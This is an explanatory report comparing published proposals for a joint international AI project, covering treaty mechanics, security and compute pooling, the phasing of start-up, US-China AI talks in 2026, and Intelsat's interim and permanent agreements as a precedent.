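# Starting a joint international AI project: phases, lead times and the absorption of existing labs

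## What a joint AI project is and which proposals describe one

A joint AI project is a laboratory or programme, overseen by several governments, that develops the most advanced artificial intelligence for its members. No such project exists yet. Since 2023 researchers and policy institutes have published a handful of designs, most of them modelled on older intergovernmental ventures, either CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Many of the designs aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all economically useful mental work. Some of their proponents think that AGI, or AI dangerous enough to need joint control, could arrive within a few years. The lead time, which runs from the political decision to start until the project can do work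 at the frontier, is therefore important.

Several companies are developing AI at similar levels of capability, so a company that stops to fix a safety problem may lose its place to one that carries on. Brundage (2024), in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues that a single project far ahead of the rest could take its time. It could also bring together security and safety specialists who now work for rival firms. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), puts more weight on who holds power. He argues that if a coalition of democracies governs the project, no single country ends up in control of AI far beyond human ability. He also warns that several governments may decide slowly or badly, that secrets can leak from more places when there are more participants, and that one central project concentrates power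 more than well-regulated private development would. On balance, he tentatively favours the project.

### What a frontier lab needs before it can work

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A joint project would need what such a lab has, plus a few things no company has.

A joint project first needs people who know how to carry out very large training runs, and most of them already have employers. An intergovernmental lab also has to consider researchers' nationalities. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes to select researchers for expertise, check them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and try to represent many countries.

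Another resource is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Researchers measure training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. For a CERN-like body, Chatham House, the London policy institute, adds networks, laboratory space, and staff to manage relations with commercial labs.

Model weights and code are easier to move than data centres and harder to replace. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A project that starts without any firm's weights or training code has to repeat work the firms have already done. Brundage suspects that the firms' technical secrets overlap only in part, because a new capability at one company often surprises the others. If he is right, a project with access to several firms' methods would gain more than one that took over a single firm.

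A joint project would be expensive even by the standards of international science. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if compute keeps growing on trend, and proposes that the joint project should pay for training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

Security may be the hardest thing for a joint project to obtain. Brundage describes today's AI data centres as either big and insecure or secure and small, and a joint project needs one that is both big and secure. Hausenloy and colleagues would cut the facility off from the internet, divide the research into compartments and monitor the scientists' lives outside work.

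Finally, the project needs legal authority to own property, hire across borders, sign contracts and keep secrets. In some designs, somebody must also have the power to stop others from training rival models. When several governments create such powers together, they usually do it by treaty.

### The life of a treaty

Negotiation ends when the delegates adopt a text, which governments then sign. For most treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to carry out the terms, although under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) a signatory should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. A state formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve. The treaty enters into force, and so binds its parties, when a condition named in the text is met, usually a set number of ratifications.

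The Vienna Convention also allows provisional application, in which states carry out all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. States can set up an interim body (a temporary committee, secretariat or manager) to act until the permanent organisation exists.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights took about five years to reach signature, for a text that 57 countries negotiated and that does not set up a laboratory. According to Invezz's *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development* (2024), a feasibility study came in 2019, a drafting committee in 2022 and the first signatures in September 2024. Intelsat's permanent agreements were smaller in scope and more practical, but took nearly as long. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* dates the talks to 1969 and the agreements' entry into force to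 1973.

The choice of legal instrument affects the lead time. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian institute CIGI, proposes a short framework convention on shared aims, followed by separate protocols with the real commitments. The joint lab would be covered by a protocol, so states could agree on the framework quickly and still have the lab left to negotiate. *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 plan from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), would use existing law instead. The project would be a Joint Undertaking, a kind of research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EU members have already ratified that treaty, so they would not need a new one among themselves.

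### The proposals

The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and AI firms. Bostrom's *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* (2025) proposes that companies continue to develop AGI, with stronger corporate governance, a framework set by government, and shares open to investors around the world.

| Proposal | New, or built on firms? | Monopoly, or beside others? | Which states? |
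|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC, 2023 | New high-security facility | Monopoly, with a moratorium elsewhere | Open to all; the US and China as possible sponsors |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues: joint lab, 2024 | New, or adapted from an existing body | Monopoly on one tier of risky AI | A core group, later every state |
| Brundage: "CERN for AI", 2024 | Companies and countries pool resources | Beside others at first, leading in time | A small coalition that grows |
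| CFG: European "CERN for AI", 2024 and 2025 | New European institution | Beside others | EU and EEA states, plus partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada |
| Belfield: allied partnership | Governments and firms together | Takes on the largest training runs | The US and its allies |
| Bostrom: Open Global Investment, 2025 | Existing or future companies | No monopoly required | Investors from any country |
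| Forethought: "Intelsat for AGI", 2026 | New organisation that hires firms | Near-monopoly, by agreement | Nine founders led by the US; others may join |

A wholly new laboratory has to gather its own people, compute and code, while a project built on firms gets them through absorption. Absorption means that an existing lab transfers its people, compute, weights or ownership to the project, or works under the project's direction. MAGIC is closest to a wholly new laboratory, although Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs instead of a single site. Bostrom's model relies on companies operating under a government's framework, and he leaves further international agreements to whatever proves desirable and feasible. It hardly counts as a joint project in the sense used here, because several governments would oversee the work only if those agreements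 provided for it. MacAskill's plan combines the two approaches, with an intergovernmental owner and a contractor such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind doing the development.

The proposals differ most on outside programmes, meaning corporate, national or military frontier efforts that are not part of the project. MAGIC would make them illegal. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) would make the same consortium the world's only AGI project and would use a global cap on training compute to keep it so. Miotti and Wasil also drafted a treaty for the cap, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), with principles taken from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and from another 2023 draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation.

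Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose four tiers of AI, with tighter restrictions for riskier systems. The lowest tier needs no common rules, the second needs a licence, the third may exist only inside the joint lab, and nobody may build the fourth until better safeguards exist. If methods of control improve faster than capabilities, few or no models would ever have to move into the lab. If capabilities improve faster, many would, and even the lab would not build the most powerful ones. This is sensible as regulation but makes it hard to plan the lab's launch, because the founders cannot know in advance how big the lab will need to be.

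Brundage's basic definition does not include a ban, and he expects the collaboration to become the leading developer over time. CFG's first report, *CERN for AI* (2024), aims to give Europe enough computing infrastructure to build its own frontier models, so that it depends less on others. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only if the organisation approves and can verify that the model will not meaningfully automate AI research.

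A small group of countries can agree quickly, but a large one leaves fewer states outside to race the project or steal from it. The proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues needs wide membership because a moratorium with gaps would fail. MacAskill would start with only nine countries. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

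The United States would hold 52% of the votes in his plan and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other founders together hold 15%, so if every share carried a vote, all nine founders would together have 67%, just over two thirds. The arrangement is meant to appeal to Washington while giving the allies a real veto over a short list of decisions.

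These proposals are all early sketches and are presented as such. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside. Brundage blames the weak support for the idea mainly on the lack of a detailed plan. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes MacAskill's note, warns that most of it comes from a line of research the group does not currently plan to continue.

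### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government appears to have adopted any of these plans. CFG's first report quotes a more limited pledge by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Such a council might not be a frontier lab.

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's term for AI in general. The next exchange is due by November. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in the dialogue's name, since Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

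Neither statement mentions joint development. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that even for the incident channel, both countries would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

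Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue, including by exchanging good practice in testing advanced models, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Press coverage up to 21 November mentions no separate session of the dialogue or agreed rules for the incident channel.

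Other news from the same week was less encouraging for a project that includes both countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke against global regulation of AI while in Shenzhen. A worldwide monopoly like MAGIC would need shared access to compute and global rules. The allied designs could start without China, but MacAskill's would still require the US government to submit the largest American training runs to an international organisation for approval.

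## In what order the proposals would do things

Governments that wanted a joint project would have to decide what to do first and when to move on. Each phase of the start-up needs a trigger, an event that begins the phase or makes an obligation binding, and the proposals use four kinds of trigger.

A calendar date is the simplest trigger for the next phase, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone is ready. A technical achievement, such as a data centre that no outsider can break into, ties the next phase to readiness, although somebody has to judge whether it has been achieved. Under a participation trigger, nothing binds until enough states or companies have joined. This protects early joiners from acting alone, but lets the last few hold out for better terms. A crisis can change what politicians are willing to do, but planners can't choose when one happens.

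| Proposal | What starts the project | What sets off later steps or duties |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Enough participants, where commitments are conditional | Technical: security and a safety plan come before pooled capability work |
| CFG | No trigger named | Technical: capability thresholds change the institution's governance and its release of models |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | No trigger named | Technical: a model's assessed risk decides whether only the joint lab may build it |
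| Forethought (MacAskill) | A change in political mood, possibly after a crisis | Technical: training above 10^27 FLOP needs approval |

None of the four would start on a fixed date. CFG's first report gives costs for 2025 to 2028 and plans enough computing power to match the leading companies by 2026. With 2026 nearly over and no institution in place, governments have already missed the start those figures assume. Public budgets can impose firmer dates. According to Science|Business, EU science advisers who backed a European AI institute accepted that it would not be fully running until 2028, because they saw no other obvious EU funding. MacAskill sets a date only for the end of his interim arrangement, 2045 at the latest. He names nine founders, but his draft treaty sets no required number of ratifications, so it is unclear whether the project could begin without all nine.

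Technical triggers depend on who measures the risk. Under the plan by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, a scientific commission would estimate how dangerous a type of model is. Where scientists disagree, regulators would use the most cautious estimates in a reasonable range. Models would therefore go to the joint lab sooner when the risk is uncertain, so the lab would have to be ready earlier than a mid-range estimate suggests.

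### Brundage's four steps

Brundage gives the most complete sequence. Members would first develop secure chips and data centres, then work on safety together and agree on how to scale up, then pool their capability work, and finally distribute the results.

Some chips can already process data in a protected area that is harder to steal from, but a full-size model does not fit inside it. Many AI companies would like a version that works at scale. Each has little bargaining power over Nvidia while demand for chips is so high, so Brundage expects that governments will have to push Nvidia to build one. The members would also develop location trackers and tamper-proof identifiers for chips, and build large secure data centres. One option is a joint venture in which a government supplies shared power and guards, but each company keeps its own chips. The members would test whether dividing technical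 secrets among staff limits the damage from a single leaker, and an agency such as the US National Security Agency might regularly attack the defences to find weaknesses.

This step succeeds when nobody can remove model weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. Brundage aims for the highest level on a security scale from the research institute RAND. He wants the members to do the work in public, because rivals could see a secret effort as an attempt to race ahead. If they do it well and openly, he sees a serious possibility that both the United States and China would take part.

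In the safety step, companies would test each other's models for dangerous behaviour. They seldom do this now beyond the tests any customer could run. They would use AI systems to speed up safety research, and let outside scientists study the most advanced models without handing over the weights. They would also merge their policies on when it is safe to train a larger model. Brundage wants governments and the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable. He asks, for example, whether people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability. Some useful products and discoveries would come out during this period, to build political support before the end.

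The members would wait until then to combine compute, engineers and technical secrets to build much more capable AI. Brundage expects progress to speed up after that, partly because computers that had been running automated safety research could switch to capability research and large training runs. The members would stop for tests at agreed milestones, such as every time training compute grows by a set factor. He calls this scale-up the most dangerous step, though he thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than the uncoordinated scaling he expects otherwise.

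Distribution would include limited remote access to the best system, weaker models running in secure data centres around the world, and the open release of some weights. Brundage finds this step the hardest to predict because it is furthest in the future. He leaves open whether companies would sell a given technology or the project would give it away.

He puts security first. If the members pooled their methods and compute before securing the project, they would quickly advance the technology, and somebody would probably steal it. Without a safety plan, rapid progress could also go badly wrong inside the project.

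Brundage concedes that the steps would overlap. Members would test safety measures at every level of capability, begin early negotiations on the legal and commercial terms of pooling, and release some results before the final step. Capabilities would keep improving during the first two steps.

The overlap saves time because members can start on safety before they finish the data centres, but it also makes the triggers vague. The only real gate comes before the pooled capability work, and Brundage leaves open which decisions would need a majority and which would need consensus. He does recognise that if this choice is made carelessly, a member with a secret project of its own could vote to delay the others while it caught up. He suggests that randomly chosen people might make some of the decisions, since they would have no rival project to protect.

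### How companies and countries could begin

The four steps assume that several important companies and governments already want to take part. To build that willingness, Brundage suggests that participants take turns increasing their contributions. Company A might give the project 1% of its compute, company B might then give 1% of its own, A might raise its share to 3%, and so on. He writes that if the members design the process well, no single step will require anyone to take a major commercial or military risk.

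To see how far that holds, suppose two companies own equal amounts of compute, shares triple each round, and the companies spend three months checking each move before making the next. Brundage gives only the first three moves, and the other numbers are invented.

| Share given | A moves | B matches | A's excess over B if B stops instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Month 0 | Month 3 | 1 percentage point |
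| 3% | Month 6 | Month 9 | 2 points |
| 9% | Month 12 | Month 15 | 6 points |
| 27% | Month 18 | Month 21 | 18 points |
| 81% | Month 24 | Month 27 | 54 points |

By the tenth move, after 27 months, both companies have given more than 50% of their compute. A's risk is small for the first year and then grows quickly. If B stops after A's last move, A has 19% of its compute left for its own work and B has 73%. B only matches what A has given, so if A stops, the two have given equal shares. B loses out if A takes its compute back, because B is then the only one of the two that has given up compute, as much as 81% of its own. A third company that never joined would have kept all of its compute.

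Tripling therefore concentrates the risk in the last move. With equal steps of 11 points (11, 22, 33, 44 and 55%), both companies would also pass 50% after 27 months, and A would never be more than 11 points ahead. But the opening move would be 11 times larger, when the companies have least reason to trust each other. They could instead start with 1, 3 and 9% and then add 11 points a round, which would also keep the gap to at most 11 points, but they would need 39 months to pass 50%.

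Compute also makes gradual exchange look safer than it is overall, because a company can usually take back its machines but not a training method that a rival has learned. Gradual exchange therefore suits the early steps, when members mostly share computers and safety research, better than the third, when they share the secrets that make their models competitive.

Brundage's other method is the conditional commitment, which economists call an assurance contract. Each party signs a promise that binds only once enough others have signed. For example, five companies could each promise 20% of their compute on condition that at least four sign. The first three would owe nothing until a fourth joined, and then all four would owe their shares. Treaties often work this way, taking effect only after a minimum number of ratifications. The threshold is hard to set, since one holdout can block the contract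 if all five must sign, but requiring only two leaves most of the competition outside. Brundage would combine the two methods, so that each round of larger contributions could have its own threshold.

Even the first 1% might have to wait for special permission from governments. Brundage, who notes that he is not a lawyer, suspects that rival companies would need it for at least some of the cooperation, because antitrust law makes no exception for safety.

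### CFG's European institution

CFG focuses mainly on how quickly the EU could create a legal body and how that body would run its research. Its second report, the blueprint, lists a fast start after the formal proposal among seven legal requirements. CFG commissioned The Good Lobby to compare six existing models, including CERN, the EU's supercomputing body EuroHPC and the Belgian research centre Imec. The comparison favoured a Joint Undertaking under Article 187, the legal form of EuroHPC. Such a body can take public and private money, develop commercial products, set its own terms of employment and admit countries outside the EU. CFG rejected an intergovernmental organisation like the original CERN because setting one up would take too long.

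The evidence for speed is that EuroHPC, by CFG's account, was operational ten months after it was proposed, though being operational required much less of EuroHPC than it would of a frontier lab. A footnote in the blueprint quotes the European Court of Auditors, whose report on 2023 found that EuroHPC had missed its recruitment target and had only 36 staff. CFG's cost estimate assumes 3,000. The blueprint attributes part of the shortfall to restrictive hiring rules that earlier Joint Undertakings adopted and to unclear governance at EuroHPC, both of which a new body could avoid. Even so, the case shows that the EU can create a legal body within a year but gives little indication of how fast that body could hire researchers.

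CFG's timetable for the research follows that of ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious, high-risk research. A candidate to lead a programme would spend three months refining the plan and defending it before the institution's leaders and independent experts. If they approved it, the leadership would choose a security level, and the programme would run for five to seven years before its results went to companies and the public. The initial budget covers only three years, but CFG accepts that members would have to commit for longer and cites CERN, whose members promise at least seven years of funding.

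These periods do not establish when the institution would open. In the summary of its first report, CFG urged the new European Commission to write an action plan quickly but did not set a date. Once the institution existed, a Responsible Governance Plan would list capability thresholds in advance and the changes each would bring, such as more staff vetting or extra approval before a release. This is intended to keep the early organisation light and to get stricter rules agreed before anyone has to introduce them under pressure.

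The EU has since begun with computing infrastructure. Its InvestAI initiative includes €20 billion for AI gigafactories, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, but there is no joint frontier lab to go with them. Brundage's proposal would put security before computing on that scale.

### A convention first, then protocols

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with diplomacy, through a framework convention that sets up a Conference of the Parties (a regular meeting of the members) and leaves most other institutions to the protocols. The protocol on safety, which provides for the joint lab, would be an early priority because the possible harm is so great, could come within a few years, and is in every state's interest to avoid. A core group of countries could adopt this protocol first, though it should eventually cover every country.

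The lab depends on several other bodies. A commission assesses the danger of different kinds of AI, an agency recommends whether to go ahead, and a political council sets the risk thresholds and authorises training above the limit set for licensed companies. The lab could hire people and install computers before the council and agency were working, but it could not train its first restricted model. The core group would therefore have to build much of a regulatory system before its lab could do the work reserved for it.

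The Council of Europe's AI treaty gives some idea of how long the opening stage might take. It took five years to reach signature, including about two years of formal negotiations that began in spring 2022, according to GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026). Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a much faster process than usual, and a small group might manage one. If the core group waits for the convention before it starts on the protocol, the total time will be the sum of both negotiations. If it drafts both together, the convention need not delay the lab much, and their paper calls for fast practical cooperation among key states alongside the general agreement.

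*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) would put more into the convention itself. It favours a wide scope, with specific obligations on issues where states already agree, which would save a round of negotiation on those issues. A joint lab is unlikely to be one of them, because Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to talks and an incident channel. It would probably still need its own protocol.

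### Drafting the treaty before a crisis

MacAskill thinks it is worth working out a treaty before governments want one. In his Forethought note, he argues that an event could suddenly change political opinion, and that leaders might then move quickly to create an international project. He thinks somebody should have found the best version by then, whether or not such a project is the best option overall. He expects many of his details to be wrong, but gives them so that others can criticise and improve them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues similarly argue for designing and testing measures in advance, since governments facing a sudden AI crisis might adopt bad ones.

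MacAskill also proposes an order for building the coalition. Advocacy inside the United States would lead Washington to open talks, while a small group of other democracies formed a bloc in advance. The bloc would reach an agreement with the United States, and the founders would then invite other countries to join. The allies would have more bargaining power together than separately, and some could, for example, threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. MacAskill admits that such threats look unlikely today but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

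Much therefore depends on whether American leaders see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet, or take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, AI progress would become extremely fast, with algorithms perhaps becoming 100,000 times as efficient within a year. MacAskill considers an international project more likely if leaders take this possibility seriously, but he expects them to see AI as something closer to electricity or the internet. His treaty is thus partly a preparation for circumstances that he thinks will probably not arise, and he suggests making political leaders more aware that an intelligence explosion is possible.

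MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, also proposes an "intelligence explosion convention", an event that could itself prompt governments to act. According to an AI-generated abstract of the proposal, countries that verifiably paused AI development could send delegates to draft treaties during the short period before some states became irreversibly more powerful than others.

A ready draft would help most with questions that stay the same whatever the crisis, such as how to count votes or who owns the models. It would help less with membership. If spies in one founding country stole a model, for instance, the others might no longer want to share weights with it. A draft also can't shorten ratification, hiring or construction. The technical work in Brundage's first step usefully complements a draft because it needs no treaty. He wants governments and companies to urgently pursue the highest level of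 security even if they never create a joint project.

### Progress outside the project

AI elsewhere keeps advancing while the members work on security and safety. By the time a project that follows Brundage's order is ready to pool its capabilities, an outside company or country might already have built the AI that the members wanted to handle with care.

Brundage replies in part that his plan does not stop anyone at the start. Member companies would keep improving their own models during the first two steps, then speed up by working together. He also expects the project to learn from researchers around the world while leaking few of its own secrets. Even if China matched the members' compute, which he regards as a big assumption, the members' larger pool of engineers might get more out of the same number of chips. Governments would monitor outside programmes through surveillance and espionage,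 as they already do.

If safety research took longer than planned, the project could slow down. Brundage accepts that the number and skill of outside rivals would limit how long it could go slowly, and that his plan does not solve this problem by itself.

His reply is more convincing for the third step than for the first two. The project gets its lead mainly from pooling, which comes late in this plan. Until then the members remain competitors with separate computers and secrets, and have little of the room to slow down that a joint project is supposed to give them. If they hold back anyway, outsiders catch up, and if they keep advancing, they build more powerful models for thieves to steal before the secure data centres are ready.

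A lead may also fail to protect against certain AI abilities. Brundage thinks that some, such as designing new biological weapons, are probably dangerous however much AI the defenders have. An outside programme could gain them without overtaking the project. He thinks it very unlikely that relative compute will ever stop mattering, and suggests that the project's AI and ordinary physical defences could help protect society, but he leaves the question for further analysis.

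Brundage's plan does not initially require a ban on frontier work outside the project. Such a ban would remove some of the pressure, but to protect the first two steps, it would have to take effect before the project had much capability to share with the countries and companies that gave up their own work.

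## What interim bodies can do, and how long earlier joint projects took to start

How much an interim body can do depends on the powers its members give it and on who can sign contracts for it.

A preparatory commission only plans the permanent organisation. Its member governments draft budgets and staff rules, compare sites and organise the first meeting. An interim committee runs the project itself, approving spending and choosing equipment while the members are still negotiating the permanent terms. Members can also appoint an existing organisation to manage the project day to day, using its own staff and bank account. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill bases his proposal, had an interim committee that made the decisions and an American company that carried them out.

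For an AI project, the division of work might look like this.

| Task | Preparatory commission | Interim committee | Appointed manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A small secretariat, partly on loan from governments | A few senior staff, with the rest employed by a manager or host government | Researchers and engineers, on ordinary contracts |
| Leasing sites and computers | Compares sites and drafts contracts | Chooses a site and approves the contract | Signs the contract in its own name |
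| Money | Spends a planning budget | Calls in contributions from members | Borrows, spends and bills the members |
| Security rules | Drafts them for later use | Makes them a condition of taking part | Enforces them on its own staff and premises |

An interim committee often lacks legal personality, so it cannot own property, make contracts or go to court in its own name. A company, university or host government then has to sign contracts on its behalf. In an AI project, whoever signs may end up owning any model trained in the meantime, so the members would have to agree at the start that the weights pass to the permanent organisation.

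Without a treaty in force, an interim body cannot stop a company from training a rival model or oblige a government to keep paying. Its inspectors have no right to enter a data centre abroad. Its staff have no immunity from local courts unless the host country grants it, and governments will share secrets only under agreements they already have. National laws or provisional application of the treaty could fill some of these gaps, but only in the countries that chose them.

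A joint project can start under an interim treaty. Intelsat and CERN both started under short interim agreements that said little about the permanent organisation.

### How Intelsat began

President Kennedy publicly committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961. Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act on 27 August 1962, and Kennedy signed it four days later. The Act provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to represent the United States in a system built with other countries.

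Comsat started work without waiting for those countries. According to the company's own chronology, COMSAT (1978), it was formed on 1 February 1963, and by the end of that month it had leased a house in Washington as its headquarters and obtained a $5 million line of credit. In April 1964 it ordered an experimental satellite from Hughes Aircraft, with a second in case the first failed. In June it raised about $196 million by selling shares.

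The two interim agreements on a global communications satellite system opened for signature on 20 August 1964. Governments signed one, and each government or its chosen telecommunications body signed the other, which covered money and contracts. The agreement between governments, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), would take effect once two governments had signed it without needing later approval at home, so it entered into force the day it opened.

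Governments that needed parliamentary approval could declare that they were applying the agreement provisionally, and the others then treated them as full parties. A government that neither approved the agreement nor applied it provisionally could send an observer, who could speak but not vote, and its signature lapsed after nine months. A slow parliament therefore could not delay the project, but its country could be left out. Switzerland approved the agreement in May 1965, when the first satellite was already in orbit.

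That satellite, Early Bird, was launched on 6 April 1965, less than eight months after the signing and almost a year after Comsat ordered it. Commercial service began on 28 June. Early Bird could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel, and only five countries had access to it.

Intelsat took longer to build a global system. Its members aimed for basic global coverage in late 1967 but achieved it in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Before then, a motor failure kept one satellite out of its planned orbit, and a safety officer had to destroy a rocket that veered off course. Intelsat's speed is therefore most impressive for its first, limited service between a few countries.

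### Who controlled the interim system

The Interim Communications Satellite Committee was responsible for the system from design to operation, but owned none of it. The members jointly owned the satellites in proportion to what they had paid. Comsat signed the contracts in its own name, but had to consult the committee before inviting bids for any contract it expected to exceed $500,000, and needed the committee's approval to place one above that amount.

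The members also agreed to pay their share of what Comsat had already spent and to honour its existing contracts. This let Comsat order the satellite before anyone else had joined, with a good chance of getting most of the money back. A joint AI project could use the same method to order chips or reserve a data centre early, if a company or government accepted the risk that the others would never sign. Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which the negotiators based on estimates of telephone traffic. The agreement's annex gives the United States 61.0% of the votes. Forethought's history of Intelsat gives 60.1%, but the 19 shares in the annex add up to 100% only with 61.0%.

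New members could together take up to 17% of the votes, which would reduce existing members' shares in proportion. The American share could therefore fall from 61.0% to 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83), but not below half. If it had started at 60.1%, it could have fallen to 49.9%.

For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so at least one European government had to agree. If the committee could not settle certain urgent matters, such as a particular launch or contract, within 60 days, the extra support required fell to 8.5%, and the United States could go ahead with the support of only those three countries.

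In practice, the committee took most decisions unanimously. The voting rules still mattered because members knew what would happen if they could not agree. The Europeans could delay an urgent launch by two months, which gave them a reason to bargain rather than hold out.

### Why the first agreement was quick

The United States and its partners negotiated the interim agreements almost from scratch in two years. The US government had not discussed the idea with other governments before the 1962 Act and had given little thought to what an international arrangement would look like.

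The American government was in a hurry because it wanted a victory in the space race, where the Soviet Union was ahead. It also wanted to act before the telephone company AT&T built a satellite system that served mainly rich countries, and before new transatlantic cables made satellites less profitable.

American officials kept the negotiating group small. Within a month of the Act, they had decided not to negotiate through the United Nations, because they feared the Soviet Union would stall and poorer countries would demand one vote per country. The European governments negotiated as a bloc to increase their bargaining power, which also meant the Americans had fewer separate talks to hold.

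Comsat saved the members the time they would have needed to create an organisation and hire its staff. It also ordered the satellite from Hughes early, so construction overlapped with the negotiations. If Comsat had waited until the signing to order it and the work had taken just as long, Early Bird would have launched in August 1965 instead of April.

The negotiators also put off the hardest questions. The United States got terms that favoured it, and in return promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The Europeans expected to be in a stronger position by then because they would have better technology.

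Some of the speed came from how unequal the partners were. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they took the best terms they could get. Forethought concedes that AI could be different. The Netherlands makes chipmaking machines that nobody can currently replace, and allies who know how much they are needed may hold out for longer.

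### How the members renegotiated

Under the interim agreement, the committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The parties were to aim to have new terms in force by 1 January 1970.

The report and the conference were on time, but the agreement was more than three years late. Delegates met for about four weeks in early 1969, sent the competing proposals to a preparatory committee, and met again a year later. Japan and Australia then proposed a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of 1970 turning it into a draft. Delegates agreed the text at a final conference in May 1971, and governments began signing in August.

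The interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so the delay did not interrupt the service. The delay suited the United States, which kept its majority in the meantime. According to Forethought, the American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

The permanent agreement could take effect only once two thirds of the interim members had joined, and those members also had to hold two thirds of the old voting shares. The United States held more than half of the shares, so it could have blocked the agreement by refusing to join. The agreement also had to take effect within 18 months of opening for signature, or the members would have had to continue under the interim terms. It took effect in February 1973, in the last of those months.

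The permanent agreement (INTELSAT 1971) made INTELSAT a legal person and the owner of the satellites. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on its board, and the other board members shared any excess equally. Comsat stayed as a contractor for six years while the organisation built up its own management.

So the United States, the leading power, gave up its majority although it could have refused, perhaps partly because it already had what it most wanted. It had secured an early choice of satellites in geostationary orbit, which need simpler ground stations and so suited poorer countries and the American military. It cared less about its influence over later decisions.

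### MacAskill's interim clause

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought borrows this two-stage method and makes the whole organisation an interim arrangement. Its members must make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If the project built AGI in 2042, for example, they would have only three years.

A good reason to delay permanent rules is that they could be badly wrong if written before AGI exists, when nobody knows how much it will be worth or what dangers it will bring. MacAskill wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where it can. A promise to renegotiate may also persuade the allies to accept an American majority at the start.

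The clause has some practical gaps, however. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people, and would have an expert committee decide, if necessary, when the project has reached that point. An AI that falls short of this definition could still give its host country a large military or economic advantage, and the host would then have a reason to argue that the five years had not begun. The draft's list of major decisions doesn't include choosing the experts, so that would presumably need only a simple majority, which the United States has.

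Intelsat's interim agreement required the permanent terms to follow the original principles, stay open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect members' investments and give all parties a chance to help set general policy. MacAskill's draft has no such list of conditions and no rule for a missed deadline.

New terms would presumably count as an amendment to the treaty, and amendments need two thirds of the votes. Everyone except the United States could together hold at most 48%, so the United States could keep the old terms by refusing to agree to new ones.

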